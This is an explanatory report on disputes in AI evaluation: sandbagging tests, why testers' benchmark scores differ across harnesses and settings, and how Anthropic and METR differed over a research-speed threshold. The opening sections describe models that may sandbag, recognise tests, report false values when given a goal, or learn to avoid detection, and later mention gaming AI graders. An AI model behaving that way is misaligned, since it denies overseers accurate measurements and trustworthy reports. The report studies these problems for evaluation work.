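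Apollo also tested directly for sandbagging by giving GPT-5.6 Sol an incentive to answer questions wrongly, and the model's accuracy did not drop. But in another sandbagging assessment, the model was completely wrong about the purpose of the test in about 70% of samples. A model that misunderstands the test may fail to sandbag because it has not noticed a reason to. Like any negative result, a finding of "no sandbagging" needs an estimate of how likely the test was to detect sandbagging if it occurred.

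Evaluators should test dangerous abilities on a version of the model without refusals, but that version may be less honest than the one the developer releases. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* describes an experiment that gave the model a goal and checked whether it would report a false value. Ordinary GPT-5 did so in 3% of runs, and the version without refusals did so in 93%. The experiment did not measure sandbagging, but it shows that evidence about the released model's honesty may not apply to the version that produced the low score.

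More realistic tests may help. OpenAI found very little metagaming when it had GPT-5.6 Sol continue real conversations that users had begun with an earlier model. Such a test would be harder to arrange for biological weapons, because few ordinary conversations involve this work and an unusual request may itself lead the model to suspect a test.

GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehavior somewhat reassured METR, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR could become more worried if a later model showed far fewer such problems, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks outsiders cannot use a traditional pre-release test to determine whether this has happened, and would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

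## Why do two testers get different scores for the same model?

Two testers can give the same model very different scores even if it neither cheats nor holds back. Often the testers used different setups and both scores are correct, even though the testers seem to disagree about what the model can do.

A single setting can greatly change a model's score. In November 2026, researchers reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had raised the score of a small open model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 from 7.9% to 48.1% by editing 0.016% of its weights. According to Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026), the 7.9% came from testing the unedited model in its "thinking" mode, where it repeated itself until it reached the token limit on 93% of the problems. With thinking off, the default, it scored 44% to 52% under the same limit. The edit stopped much of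 the repetition but seems to have added little mathematical ability. Similar edits to a Google model that rarely repeats itself raised its score from 6.8% to at most 7.7%.

### Where the differences come from

Most differences between testers' scores come from six parts of the setup. In the table, FrontierMath is a set of advanced mathematics problems and ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games.

| What differs | Example | Results |
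|---|---|---|
| Model version | OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath, before and after its release | about 25% and about 10% |
| Harness | GPT-6.2 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, with a standard and an adapted harness | 70.3% and 100% |
| Budget | GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, at low and at maximum reasoning effort | 17.5% and 62.7% |
| Choice of tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3, on unpublished and on public games | 7.8% and 13.3% |
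| Scoring | A model that finishes every ARC-AGI-3 level in twice as many moves as people need | 25% for efficiency, 100% for completion |
| Product or developer interface | Claude on questions about voting | about a third of answers wrong; the testers and Anthropic disagree about whether the interface mattered |

The o3 scores may also differ for other reasons, because the version was not the only thing that changed between the two tests. The scoring example is a calculation from ARC-AGI-3's formula.

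Two testers who agree on a scoring rule can still get different results if they use different graders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds GPT-6.2 Astra very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. A tester who uses an AI grader might therefore give it a better score than one who has experts grade the answers.

### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit unrelated to the Alignment Research Center, launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. Each task is a turn-based game on a grid of coloured squares, and the player has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that at least two people beat each game on their only attempt. The best model at launch scored 0.51%.

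The score depends on efficiency as well as success. For each level, ARC Prize compares the model's number of actions with the median among people who completed it. The forum user momom2 objects that the formula penalises extra actions quadratically and gives the hardest levels the most weight. Under such a formula, a model that completed every level with 19% more actions than the human baseline would score about 70%, even though it failed none of the games.

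OpenAI challenged the setup in July. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% on the games ARC Prize uses for its official ranking, although it had beaten commercial video games. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company traced much of the problem to two features of the official harness:

- After every move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them.
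- Once the record of a game exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest part.

OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with compaction, which summarises the model's earlier history when it grows too long. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize then tested OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, in both ways. It kept its standard harness and added an adapted one that uses the developer's own features for managing memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at each level of reasoning effort:

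| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported the 99.9% and said that the model saturated the test. The difference between that figure and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% doesn't measure the gain from one model to the next, because the 7.8% came from the standard harness and the 99.9% did not. On the standard harness, the best score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, still a very large improvement.

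The opposite mistake is to credit the harness with everything, as The Next Web did in its headline *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. A harness that preserves a model's plans helps only if the plans are good. GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% with much the same memory features, although on different games.

In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard harness and 100% on the adapted one. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard harness, according to Mowshowitz's review. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports slightly different results from December 4, including 81.2% for Fable on the same harness. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% on the standard harness and 97.5% on the adapted one.

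Fable leads on the standard harness. Astra has the highest score overall, but comparing its 100% with Fable's 79% or 81.2% would be unfair to Fable, because only Astra had the adapted harness. Small differences also mean little, because ARC Prize's policy is to use a single run without averaging. Fable's two scores might differ by chance or because the runs used different reasoning levels.

### The arguments for each harness

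ARC Prize wants a standard harness partly to compare companies' models under the same conditions. It also thinks that a future artificial general intelligence, a system that can learn any skill as efficiently as a person, should be able to solve the games with a minimal interface.

Another reason to distrust elaborate harnesses is that the score can reflect the intelligence of the people who built them. The Decoder reported at the benchmark's launch that ARC Prize wanted to measure only the model's intelligence. Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-made harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The harness evidently contained much of the solution to the familiar game.

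This is a good argument against a harness built for particular games, but a weaker one against letting the model keep its earlier reasoning. OpenAI's memory features contain nothing about the games, and the company uses them in its own products. It also trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available. The standard harness therefore tests them under conditions few users would choose.

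ARC Prize points out that people and models received the same information and possible actions. But the people could remember their thoughts from a minute earlier, whereas a model in the standard harness must rely on the notes it chose to write. momom2 likens disallowing harnesses to forbidding models from reasoning in writing on ARC Prize's first benchmark. That comparison seems fair for a harness that provides basic memory, but less so for one that includes programs for searching the game.

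The adapted harness has disadvantages too. Each company's memory features work differently, so comparing two adapted scores partly compares those features. ARC Prize also cannot read the reasoning that OpenAI's system preserves, so it could miss evidence that the model recognised a test or planned to cheat.

### What each score supports

The scores of 70.3% and 100% are compatible because they belong to different measured statements:

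- On the standard harness, with its own notes as its main memory, GPT-6.2 Astra achieved 70.3% on ARC Prize's efficiency measure. This supports comparisons with other models on the same harness.
- With OpenAI's memory features, GPT-6.2 Astra achieved 100% on that measure. This shows that the model can match the human baseline on these games in a setup that customers can use.

A safety decision should again depend on the higher score. If a developer had promised extra safeguards for any model that reached 80%, the standard score would have put Astra below the threshold, even though its users could get 100% by turning on two features.

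Neither score shows that Astra is a general intelligence. ARC Prize said from the start that a near-perfect score on the test would not prove this, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

A complete statement of a score would also include the budget. ARC Prize caps each evaluation run at $10,000, but its published costs for GPT-6 Astra range from about $17,000 to $50,000. It may have made an exception, or the totals may cover more than one run. More reasoning effort did not always cost more. On the standard harness, the maximum setting cost about $26,000 and the setting with no reasoning cost about $50,000, so stating the number of tokens is more informative than writing "low effort".

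### OpenAI's o3 and FrontierMath

The dispute over OpenAI's o3 had more possible causes, and nobody published a test that separated them. Candid.Technology reported that when OpenAI unveiled o3 in December 2024, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said the company could get over 25% on FrontierMath "in aggressive test-time compute settings". The next-best model had solved 2%.

OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025. Two days later Epoch AI, which created FrontierMath, published its own result of about 10%, which Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3*, presented as a reason to scrutinise benchmark claims closely. Four explanations were available:

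- **Version.** OpenAI said it had tuned the released model for speed, according to Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*. ARC Prize, which had tested o3 before its release, also described the public version as a different model.
- **Budget.** OpenAI may have let the model do much more computation on each problem.
- **Harness.** Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a more powerful one.
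- **Tasks.** Epoch AI used a newer collection of 290 problems, while OpenAI may have used an earlier one of 180.

The change of tasks probably cannot explain the whole gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems means 45 solutions. If the newer collection still contained all the old problems, a model that solved the same 45 problems and failed every new one would score 15.5%, well above 10%. Some of the gap would then have to come from the version, the budget, the harness or chance.

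The results OpenAI published in December included a lower bound that matched Epoch AI's score, as BusinessGhana noted. But people remembered the 25% figure, and a customer could easily have taken it to describe the product they would get.

Some people suspected that the scores differed because OpenAI had trained on the test questions. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* disclosed that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the questions, and could see the problems and solutions for all but 50. Epoch AI's lead mathematician said they personally believed OpenAI had not trained on them. A score on the 50 withheld problems would be better evidence, but with so few problems, a model that would solve 25% of such problems on average could easily score anywhere from 14% to 38%.

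Epoch AI's result was good evidence of what the public version did in Epoch AI's setup. It did not show that OpenAI lacked a more capable system, which is what would matter in deciding whether the company had crossed a safety threshold. The dispute no longer bears on what OpenAI's models can do, since OpenAI now reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 98% on Tier 4, the benchmark's hardest set of problems.

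### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple made a negative claim that drew far more attention than most. Their paper, *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested models that reason in writing, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on four kinds of puzzle:

- In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.
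- In Checker Jumping, red and blue pieces on a line have to swap sides.
- In River Crossing, pairs of people cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left together.
- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

The researchers made each puzzle harder by adding disks, pieces, pairs or blocks, and a program checked every move. On the easiest puzzles, ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models. Reasoning helped on puzzles of medium difficulty. Beyond some point, both kinds of model fell to zero accuracy. As the reasoning models approached that point, they began to write less reasoning, although they had tokens left. Giving them the algorithm for Tower of Hanoi did not noticeably delay the collapse.

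Critics soon found problems with the test. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Alex Lawsen, with Anthropic's Claude Opus listed as co-author, pointed out that the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs were impossible to solve with the boat the researchers specified, so the scoring program had marked the models wrong for not solving them. Lawsen also argued that the models ran out of room to write their answers, and reported that the models could write a short program that solved Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. Lawsen later said that the reply had begun as a joke and contained mistakes.

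The objection that the models lacked room to write the answer is only partly right. Tower of Hanoi with N disks takes at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves, and the models had up to 64,000 tokens. If each move takes about ten tokens to write, the full answer for 13 disks takes about 82,000 tokens, which is over the limit. But accuracy had already collapsed by ten disks, where the full answer takes about 10,000 tokens and a model could have written it out twice with plenty of room left.

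The scoring offers a better explanation for much of the collapse. One wrong move spoils the whole answer, so a small and constant chance of error on each move is enough to make accuracy plunge as the puzzles grow:

| Disks | Moves needed | Chance of a perfect answer at 99% accuracy per move | At 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically zero | 2% |

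A model with 99% accuracy per move would seem to lose the ability to solve Tower of Hanoi somewhere between five and ten disks, even though its reasoning had not changed. Errors accumulating over many moves cannot explain all of Apple's results, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed a River Crossing puzzle with three pairs, which can be solved in only 11 moves.

Later work supported each side in part. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated two of the experiments. They asked for the Tower of Hanoi solution in smaller steps, which removed most of the problem with output limits, but the models still had trouble at around eight disks. For River Crossing, they used only solvable puzzles, and the models solved some with more than 100 pairs. However, the number of pairs is a poor guide to difficulty, because with a large enough boat, one short pattern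 of crossings works for any number of pairs.

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (November 2025), Meyerson and colleagues showed how much a harness can add to a model's performance. They divided Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks into single moves and had several fresh copies of a small model vote on each one. The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. This shows that a model that makes occasional mistakes can still complete a very long task if the software around it catches them, though not that the model could have worked out the solution alone, because the researchers supplied the strategy.

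The Apple paper still supports a narrower claim, that the reasoning models of early 2025 were unreliable at carrying out long procedures in a single written answer, even when they had the algorithm and enough room. It also showed that the models reasoned less as the puzzles became too hard, though this may partly have been a sensible response to having to write out an enormous list.

The River Crossing results for six or more pairs are invalid, and so is any general conclusion that reasoning models cannot really reason. Faisal notes that by late 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge had produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis working with Claude. Models of that kind might still make mistakes in a list of 10,000 moves, so such mistakes reveal little about reasoning in general.

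### Chatbots on voting questions

Sometimes testers and developers disagree about whether a test covered the product at all. Before the American elections of November 2026, the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good had seven chatbots tested on questions about how to vote. NPR reported in November that 14% of the answers from October were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

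Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, which programmers use to send text to a model from their own software. This interface may leave out instructions, web search or election notices that the company adds to its public chatbot. If so, the error rate would be accurate for the developer interface but too high for the public chatbot.

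The non-profit said that it got comparable results on the web version. This was the right check, because most voters use the website. The result counts against Anthropic's explanation, but how strongly depends on how many questions the non-profit asked. If the true error rates were 33% on the developer interface and 20% on the website, testers would need about 180 questions per interface to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, assuming they drew a separate random sample for each. They would need fewer if they used the same questions on both. The two error rates and the number of questions behind each would therefore be much more useful than the word "comparable".

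The right interface depends on the claim being tested. Testers should use the product with all its safeguards on to measure what voters are told, but they need a version without refusals to test for dangerous abilities. Anthropic's objection is therefore reasonable for a test of voting advice, but it would be a poor defence against a finding that a model has a dangerous ability.

### How to settle a dispute about scores

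Two testers who disagree can usually find out why if they are willing to share their setups. They could proceed as follows:

1. **Exchange setups.** Each gives the other the exact model version, harness, settings, tasks, scoring script and transcripts, and then tries to reproduce the other's score without changing anything. If one of them cannot, the cause is chance, a bug or a difference that nobody wrote down.
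2. **Rescore the existing runs.** Before paying for new runs, they apply both scoring rules to both sets of transcripts, and compare results on the tasks they have in common. This would have quickly exposed the impossible River Crossing puzzles.
3. **Change one element at a time.** They start from one setup and replace the version, harness, budget and interface in turn, recording the score after each change.
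4. **Report two scores.** They publish a common score, from a setup that they apply to every model, and a best-effort score, from the best setup either of them can find for this model.

The order of the changes in the third step can greatly affect how much of the gap each one appears to explain. GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2% on the standard harness with no reasoning and 98.6% on the adapted harness with maximum reasoning, a gap of 63.4 points. If testers increase the reasoning first, it adds 27.5 points and the new harness adds 35.9. If they change the harness first, it adds 61.5 points and the reasoning adds only 1.9. Testers who suspect that two elements affect each other should therefore run all four combinations, and should not say that the gap is "mostly" due to one element after trying only one order.

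This can be expensive. Those four results for Astra cost about $117,000 in total at list prices. Testers can save money by using a random sample of the tasks, but they then need to allow for chance differences in the scores. If a model gets half the questions right on average, two testers with identical setups who each give it 100 independent questions will often get scores several points apart, and about one time in twenty the gap will be 14 points or more.

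Testers hoping for a high score can inflate it, so a best-effort score needs some safeguards. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program and plan with it. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 95.35% on the public games, compared with 13.3% on the official harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's two settings. But whenever the model scored below 80 on a game, the team reran the game with greater reasoning effort and kept the higher score. This is reasonable for finding out what a model can do, but it makes the score unsuitable for ranking the model against others that had one try. The people who built the harness also had access to the public games, so showing that the harness works more widely would require a test on unseen games.

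If a developer withdraws the version it tested, outside testers can no longer run that version to find out why their scores differ. After OpenAI replaced the December version of o3 with the public one, Epoch AI could not run the old version in its own harness. A developer that publishes a score should keep the version it tested available to outside testers for as long as it relies on the score. If the tasks or the harness are confidential, a third party could run both setups and publish how much each difference between them contributed to the gap in scores.

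ARC Prize already does much of this. It publishes its harness and game recordings, and now labels standard and adapted scores separately. Testers who can reproduce each other's scores may still disagree about whether the model has crossed a threshold if they interpret the threshold differently. More runs will not resolve that disagreement.

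## How did Anthropic and METR come to differ over a research-speed threshold?

In 2026 Anthropic and METR disagreed about whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research enough to cross a threshold in the company's safety policy. By November METR had seen a great deal of Anthropic's private data, and the two sides' figures were close. They disagreed mostly about what the threshold meant and how to describe an estimate that fell almost exactly on it.

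Anthropic has a threshold for research speed because faster AI research could bring every other dangerous ability sooner. If models greatly speed up that research, a developer may not have time to prepare safeguards.

### The staff survey of February 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February relied mainly on a staff survey with 16 respondents for its evidence about Claude Opus 4.6. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its harness and tools. Anthropic reported that none of the respondents believed the model met the threshold.

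METR published a review of this argument in May. METR found that the lowest answer employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 1% and one who put it at 45% would have chosen the same answer, so even a unanimous result could not show that the chance was small. METR suggested adding an option such as "<1% chance", or letting people enter any percentage.

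Five of the 16 respondents did not choose the lowest answer at first. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It did not follow up in the same way with the other 11, who might also have misread the question.

Following up with only one side can bias a survey even if nobody feels pressured. Suppose that eight of 16 people believe a model meets a threshold, and that two people on each side misread the question and give the wrong answer. The mistakes cancel out, and the survey correctly counts eight believers. If the company then talks only to the eight people who answered yes, it will correct the two mistaken yes answers but miss the two mistaken no answers, and the count will fall to six.

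METR saw only summaries of Anthropic's follow-up conversations and had no reason to think that the company had put strong pressure on anyone. But it found that one of the five had never directly given the lower answer, although Anthropic had counted this person as a no. METR objected to the miscount in its original review, then dropped the objection from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

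The survey's wording may also have biased people towards low answers. Staff read at the start that their answers were a main input "on ruling out or in" the next level of safeguards, and the key table was about abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR considered both this and the small sample minor problems.

METR had more serious doubts about whether employees can judge how much AI helps them at all. In a randomised trial METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 19% slower. The trial suggests that people's impressions of how much AI helps them are a poor basis for ruling anything out. It gives no reason to think that Anthropic's staff underrated AI, since the programmers overrated it.

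Despite all this, METR agreed that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's own tests supported this conclusion, and the public had been using the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of science. Anthropic had also privately shared examples of the model's mistakes and other internal data. With only the evidence in the original risk report, METR would probably have disagreed.

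METR also thought that Anthropic had ruled out the wrong thing, because AI could dramatically speed up research without replacing researchers entirely. For instance, it could do all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the overall direction.

### What the twofold threshold requires

Anthropic's policy does cover that possibility. Under the version in force since July 2026, Anthropic considers its threshold for automated research met in either of two cases. In one, its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. In the other, there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress for reasons that probably relate to automation. The dispute with METR was about the dramatic acceleration, which Anthropic defines as follows:

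- Anthropic must "observe or expect" the faster progress. A forecast is therefore enough.
- The pace must be "double the rate of progress", meaning that one year brings as much progress as two years would have brought before.
- The progress must be in "AI aggregate capabilities". The definition does not name an index or a set of tests.
- The pace must be double both the rate that Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions and "the fastest rate of extended progress" it has observed without them. "Extended" means over at least three generations of models.
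- It must be "plausible" that the doubling is "substantially attributable" to automation, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity. Continuing the trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

This threshold is more precise than most, but it lacks some elements of a measured statement, including the index and the confidence level. The definition requires only that AI be a plausible cause of the doubling, and it does not say how sure Anthropic must be that progress has doubled. It therefore gives no rule for a company that thinks the true figure is equally likely to be above or below 2.

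Anthropic had already cleared up one ambiguity in April. The February version referred to AI compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year", which some readers thought could mean doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic explained that it meant doubling the rate at which capabilities improve, which is much harder.

Anthropic's own example shows how much faster algorithms would have to improve to double the overall rate of progress. In a normal year, the company in the example trains with three times as much computing power as the year before, and better algorithms make each unit of it three times as effective. Together these give a ninefold improvement in one year and an 81-fold improvement in two. To achieve the 81-fold improvement in one year while computing power still only triples, the algorithms have to improve 27-fold, which normally takes three years.

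Researchers would need to become far more than three times as productive to achieve this, because they also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which labour and computing power for experiments matter equally:

speed of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute stays the same, tripling research speed takes nine times as much labour. Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, estimates that it takes four to nine times as much at the start. The requirement then grows, perhaps to about ten times, because researchers use up the easy improvements sooner. Anthropic staff have informally said that AI makes them about 12 times as productive.

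In July another METR researcher, Kwa (2026), estimated that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. Kwa started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, then adjusted for coding being only part of research. Others at METR disagreed with the estimate. Even if correct, the estimate did not show that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. In Cotra's simple model, doubling labour speeds up algorithmic progress by a factor of √2, or about 1.41. If algorithms normally account for half of all progress, as in Anthropic's example, overall progress speeds up by a factor of only about 1.2.

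### The August risk report

Anthropic published its next risk report in August. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed an internal model that was more powerful than any it sold and that it did not plan to release. In public, it acknowledged a significant speed-up of its research from AI, but "not yet by a factor of 2".

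*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public report with the private version that METR later read, in which Anthropic was less sure. The private version's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

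METR's criticism seems right. Most readers would take "not yet" to mean that Anthropic had ruled out a doubling, but privately Anthropic thought it had not. Anthropic could defend the public wording because its best estimate was below 2 and it suspected the true figure was lower still. But it could have added the sentence about plausibility to the public version without revealing much to competitors.

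Even if the figure of 1.97 had been certain, it would not have settled whether Anthropic had met the threshold, because Anthropic's policy also counts progress the company expects. A company already working at 1.97 times its old pace, with models that were still improving, would have had trouble arguing that it expected to stay below 2.

No outside reviewer had checked the report when it came out. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has some oversight of the company, could have asked for an external review but had not. METR later reviewed the section on automated research as part of a larger investigation. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but calls it "plausible that they had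 crossed their early warning threshold at the time".

Anthropic had also used the word "plausible" in its private version, so the two organisations' considered views of the summer were fairly close. METR disagreed mainly with what Anthropic had told the public.

### How METR arrived at 1.9

METR's larger investigation, published on the same day, assessed research acceleration at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent more than 11 weeks at the company between August and October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR mostly used to analyse the data.

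The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's combined benchmark index. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. They based this overall judgement on all the evidence they had seen, including some they could not publish. They stressed that the estimate was uncertain and would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

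A ratio like this is sensitive to small errors in the earlier rate. Suppose, with invented figures, that scores used to rise by 15 points a year and now rise by 28.5, which is 1.9 times as fast. If the earlier rate was actually 14.25 points, 5% lower, the ratio is exactly 2.

### What moves the estimate

The table shows how the answer depends on what the evaluators include. The estimate that excludes the newest unreleased models is an earlier figure from an Anthropic system card.

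| What the estimate covers | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, including recent unreleased ones | 1.9 |
| Anthropic's models, without the newest unreleased ones | about 1.7 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| The part of Anthropic's acceleration due to AI, on METR's tentative guess | about 1.7 |

METR's baseline runs from March 2024 to October 2025, but the policy calls for the fastest progress Anthropic sustained without significant help from AI, which may be different. Programmers were already using AI in 2025. If it sped up progress by 10% during METR's baseline period, progress without AI was slower and the ratio should be about 2.1. But if the fastest three generations in that period improved 10% faster than the average, the ratio should be about 1.7. Both 10% figures are hypothetical, but neither correction is large, and they lead to opposite answers.

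The date that separates the old pace from the new one can matter even more. In April Anthropic measured the trend in its scores up to Claude Mythos Preview. The later pace was 1.86 times the earlier one if Anthropic split the trend at the release of Opus 4.5, and about 4.3 times if it split the trend one model later, at Opus 4.6. Only two months separated Opus 4.6 from Mythos Preview, so a single strong model accounted for nearly all of the apparent acceleration.

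METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR considered two possible explanations for the difference, that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than other companies do. The policy covers Anthropic's own observations and expectations, which is a reason to use the figure for Anthropic's models alone. But if Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, some of its later gain could be measurement error.

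Any benchmark index also leaves out many capabilities. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so nobody knows how well it carries over to messier work. "Aggregate capabilities" presumably includes that work. A company could double its rate of progress on benchmarks while improving at the usual pace on tasks that are hard to score, and the definition leaves unclear whether that would count.

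People outside Anthropic could not have seen all of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Mowshowitz considers that reading untenable given recent internal models, which raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. This is a strong argument for giving evaluators internal scores, although METR did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models themselves.

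METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but thought that factors other than AI had probably mattered more in late 2025. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast as before. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) also puts AI's contribution at about 1.7.

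This 1.7 does not show that Anthropic is below the policy's threshold of 2, because the threshold applies to the total rate of progress. That rate has to double, and AI only has to be a plausible and substantial cause. Under the policy's wording, a total of 2.1 with AI responsible for 80% of the increase would qualify, even though AI alone would not have doubled the pace.

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that AI's share is below half. The argument concerns the computing power used for experiments, not for the final training of a model. If AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a strong reason to buy more computing power to test their additional ideas. Tadepalli models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If labour and compute grow by the same factor, labour contributes 55% of the gain on a logarithmic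 scale. Taking 55% of METR's 80% gives AI a share of 44%.

Counting the extra compute separately makes sense for someone deciding whether to regulate computing power, because a limit on compute would have prevented that part of the acceleration. But if Anthropic bought the compute because AI had made it more useful, AI helped cause the purchase. Either way, 44% is probably still "substantial", so Tadepalli's argument matters more for predicting future progress than for judging whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

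### Why the interval does not settle the matter

METR would have needed an interval entirely above 2 to establish that progress had at least doubled, and Anthropic would have needed one entirely below 2 to rule out a doubling. The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 includes 2, so it does neither. Treating it as a rough probability distribution centred on 1.9 gives about a 40% chance that the true ratio is above 2.

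The interval is so wide that few results could have settled the question. It runs from about 0.79 to about 1.47 times the estimate. With the same relative width, METR could have ruled out a doubling only if its estimate had been below about 1.36, and established one only if its estimate had been above about 2.53.

The central estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, which is a separate source of doubt from the statistical error in each estimate. Fixing the baseline, index and set of models beforehand would have stopped either side from picking a convenient analysis, but it would not have narrowed the interval.

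Whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold therefore depends on who bears the burden of proof. If the company must assume it has crossed the threshold until it can rule that out, then for practical purposes it had done so by November at the latest. It had not if it has to act only once someone has established a doubling. The policy does not specify which standard applies, but it counts progress that the company only expects, which suggests a cautious reading. That reading also suits the threshold's purpose as an early warning, because waiting for proof would often make the warning too late.

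The day after METR's assessment was published, Cotra, who had seen only the redacted version, thought Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold. This was a reasonable best guess, given that the central estimate was so close to 2 and that METR's judgement drew on private evidence. The published interval alone does not establish that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

### Anthropic's declaration in November

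Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had to tell investors about its risks. In a securities filing at the start of November, it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. In an amended filing on November 10, five days after METR's publication, it said it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", and said it was not relying on what it had observed from current models.

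This brought the two organisations to the same practical conclusion, but it did not settle whether progress had already doubled by July. Anthropic did not concede that it had, and METR had said only that this was plausible. Anthropic's declaration is consistent with an observed figure of 1.9, or even somewhat lower, provided the company expected it to rise.

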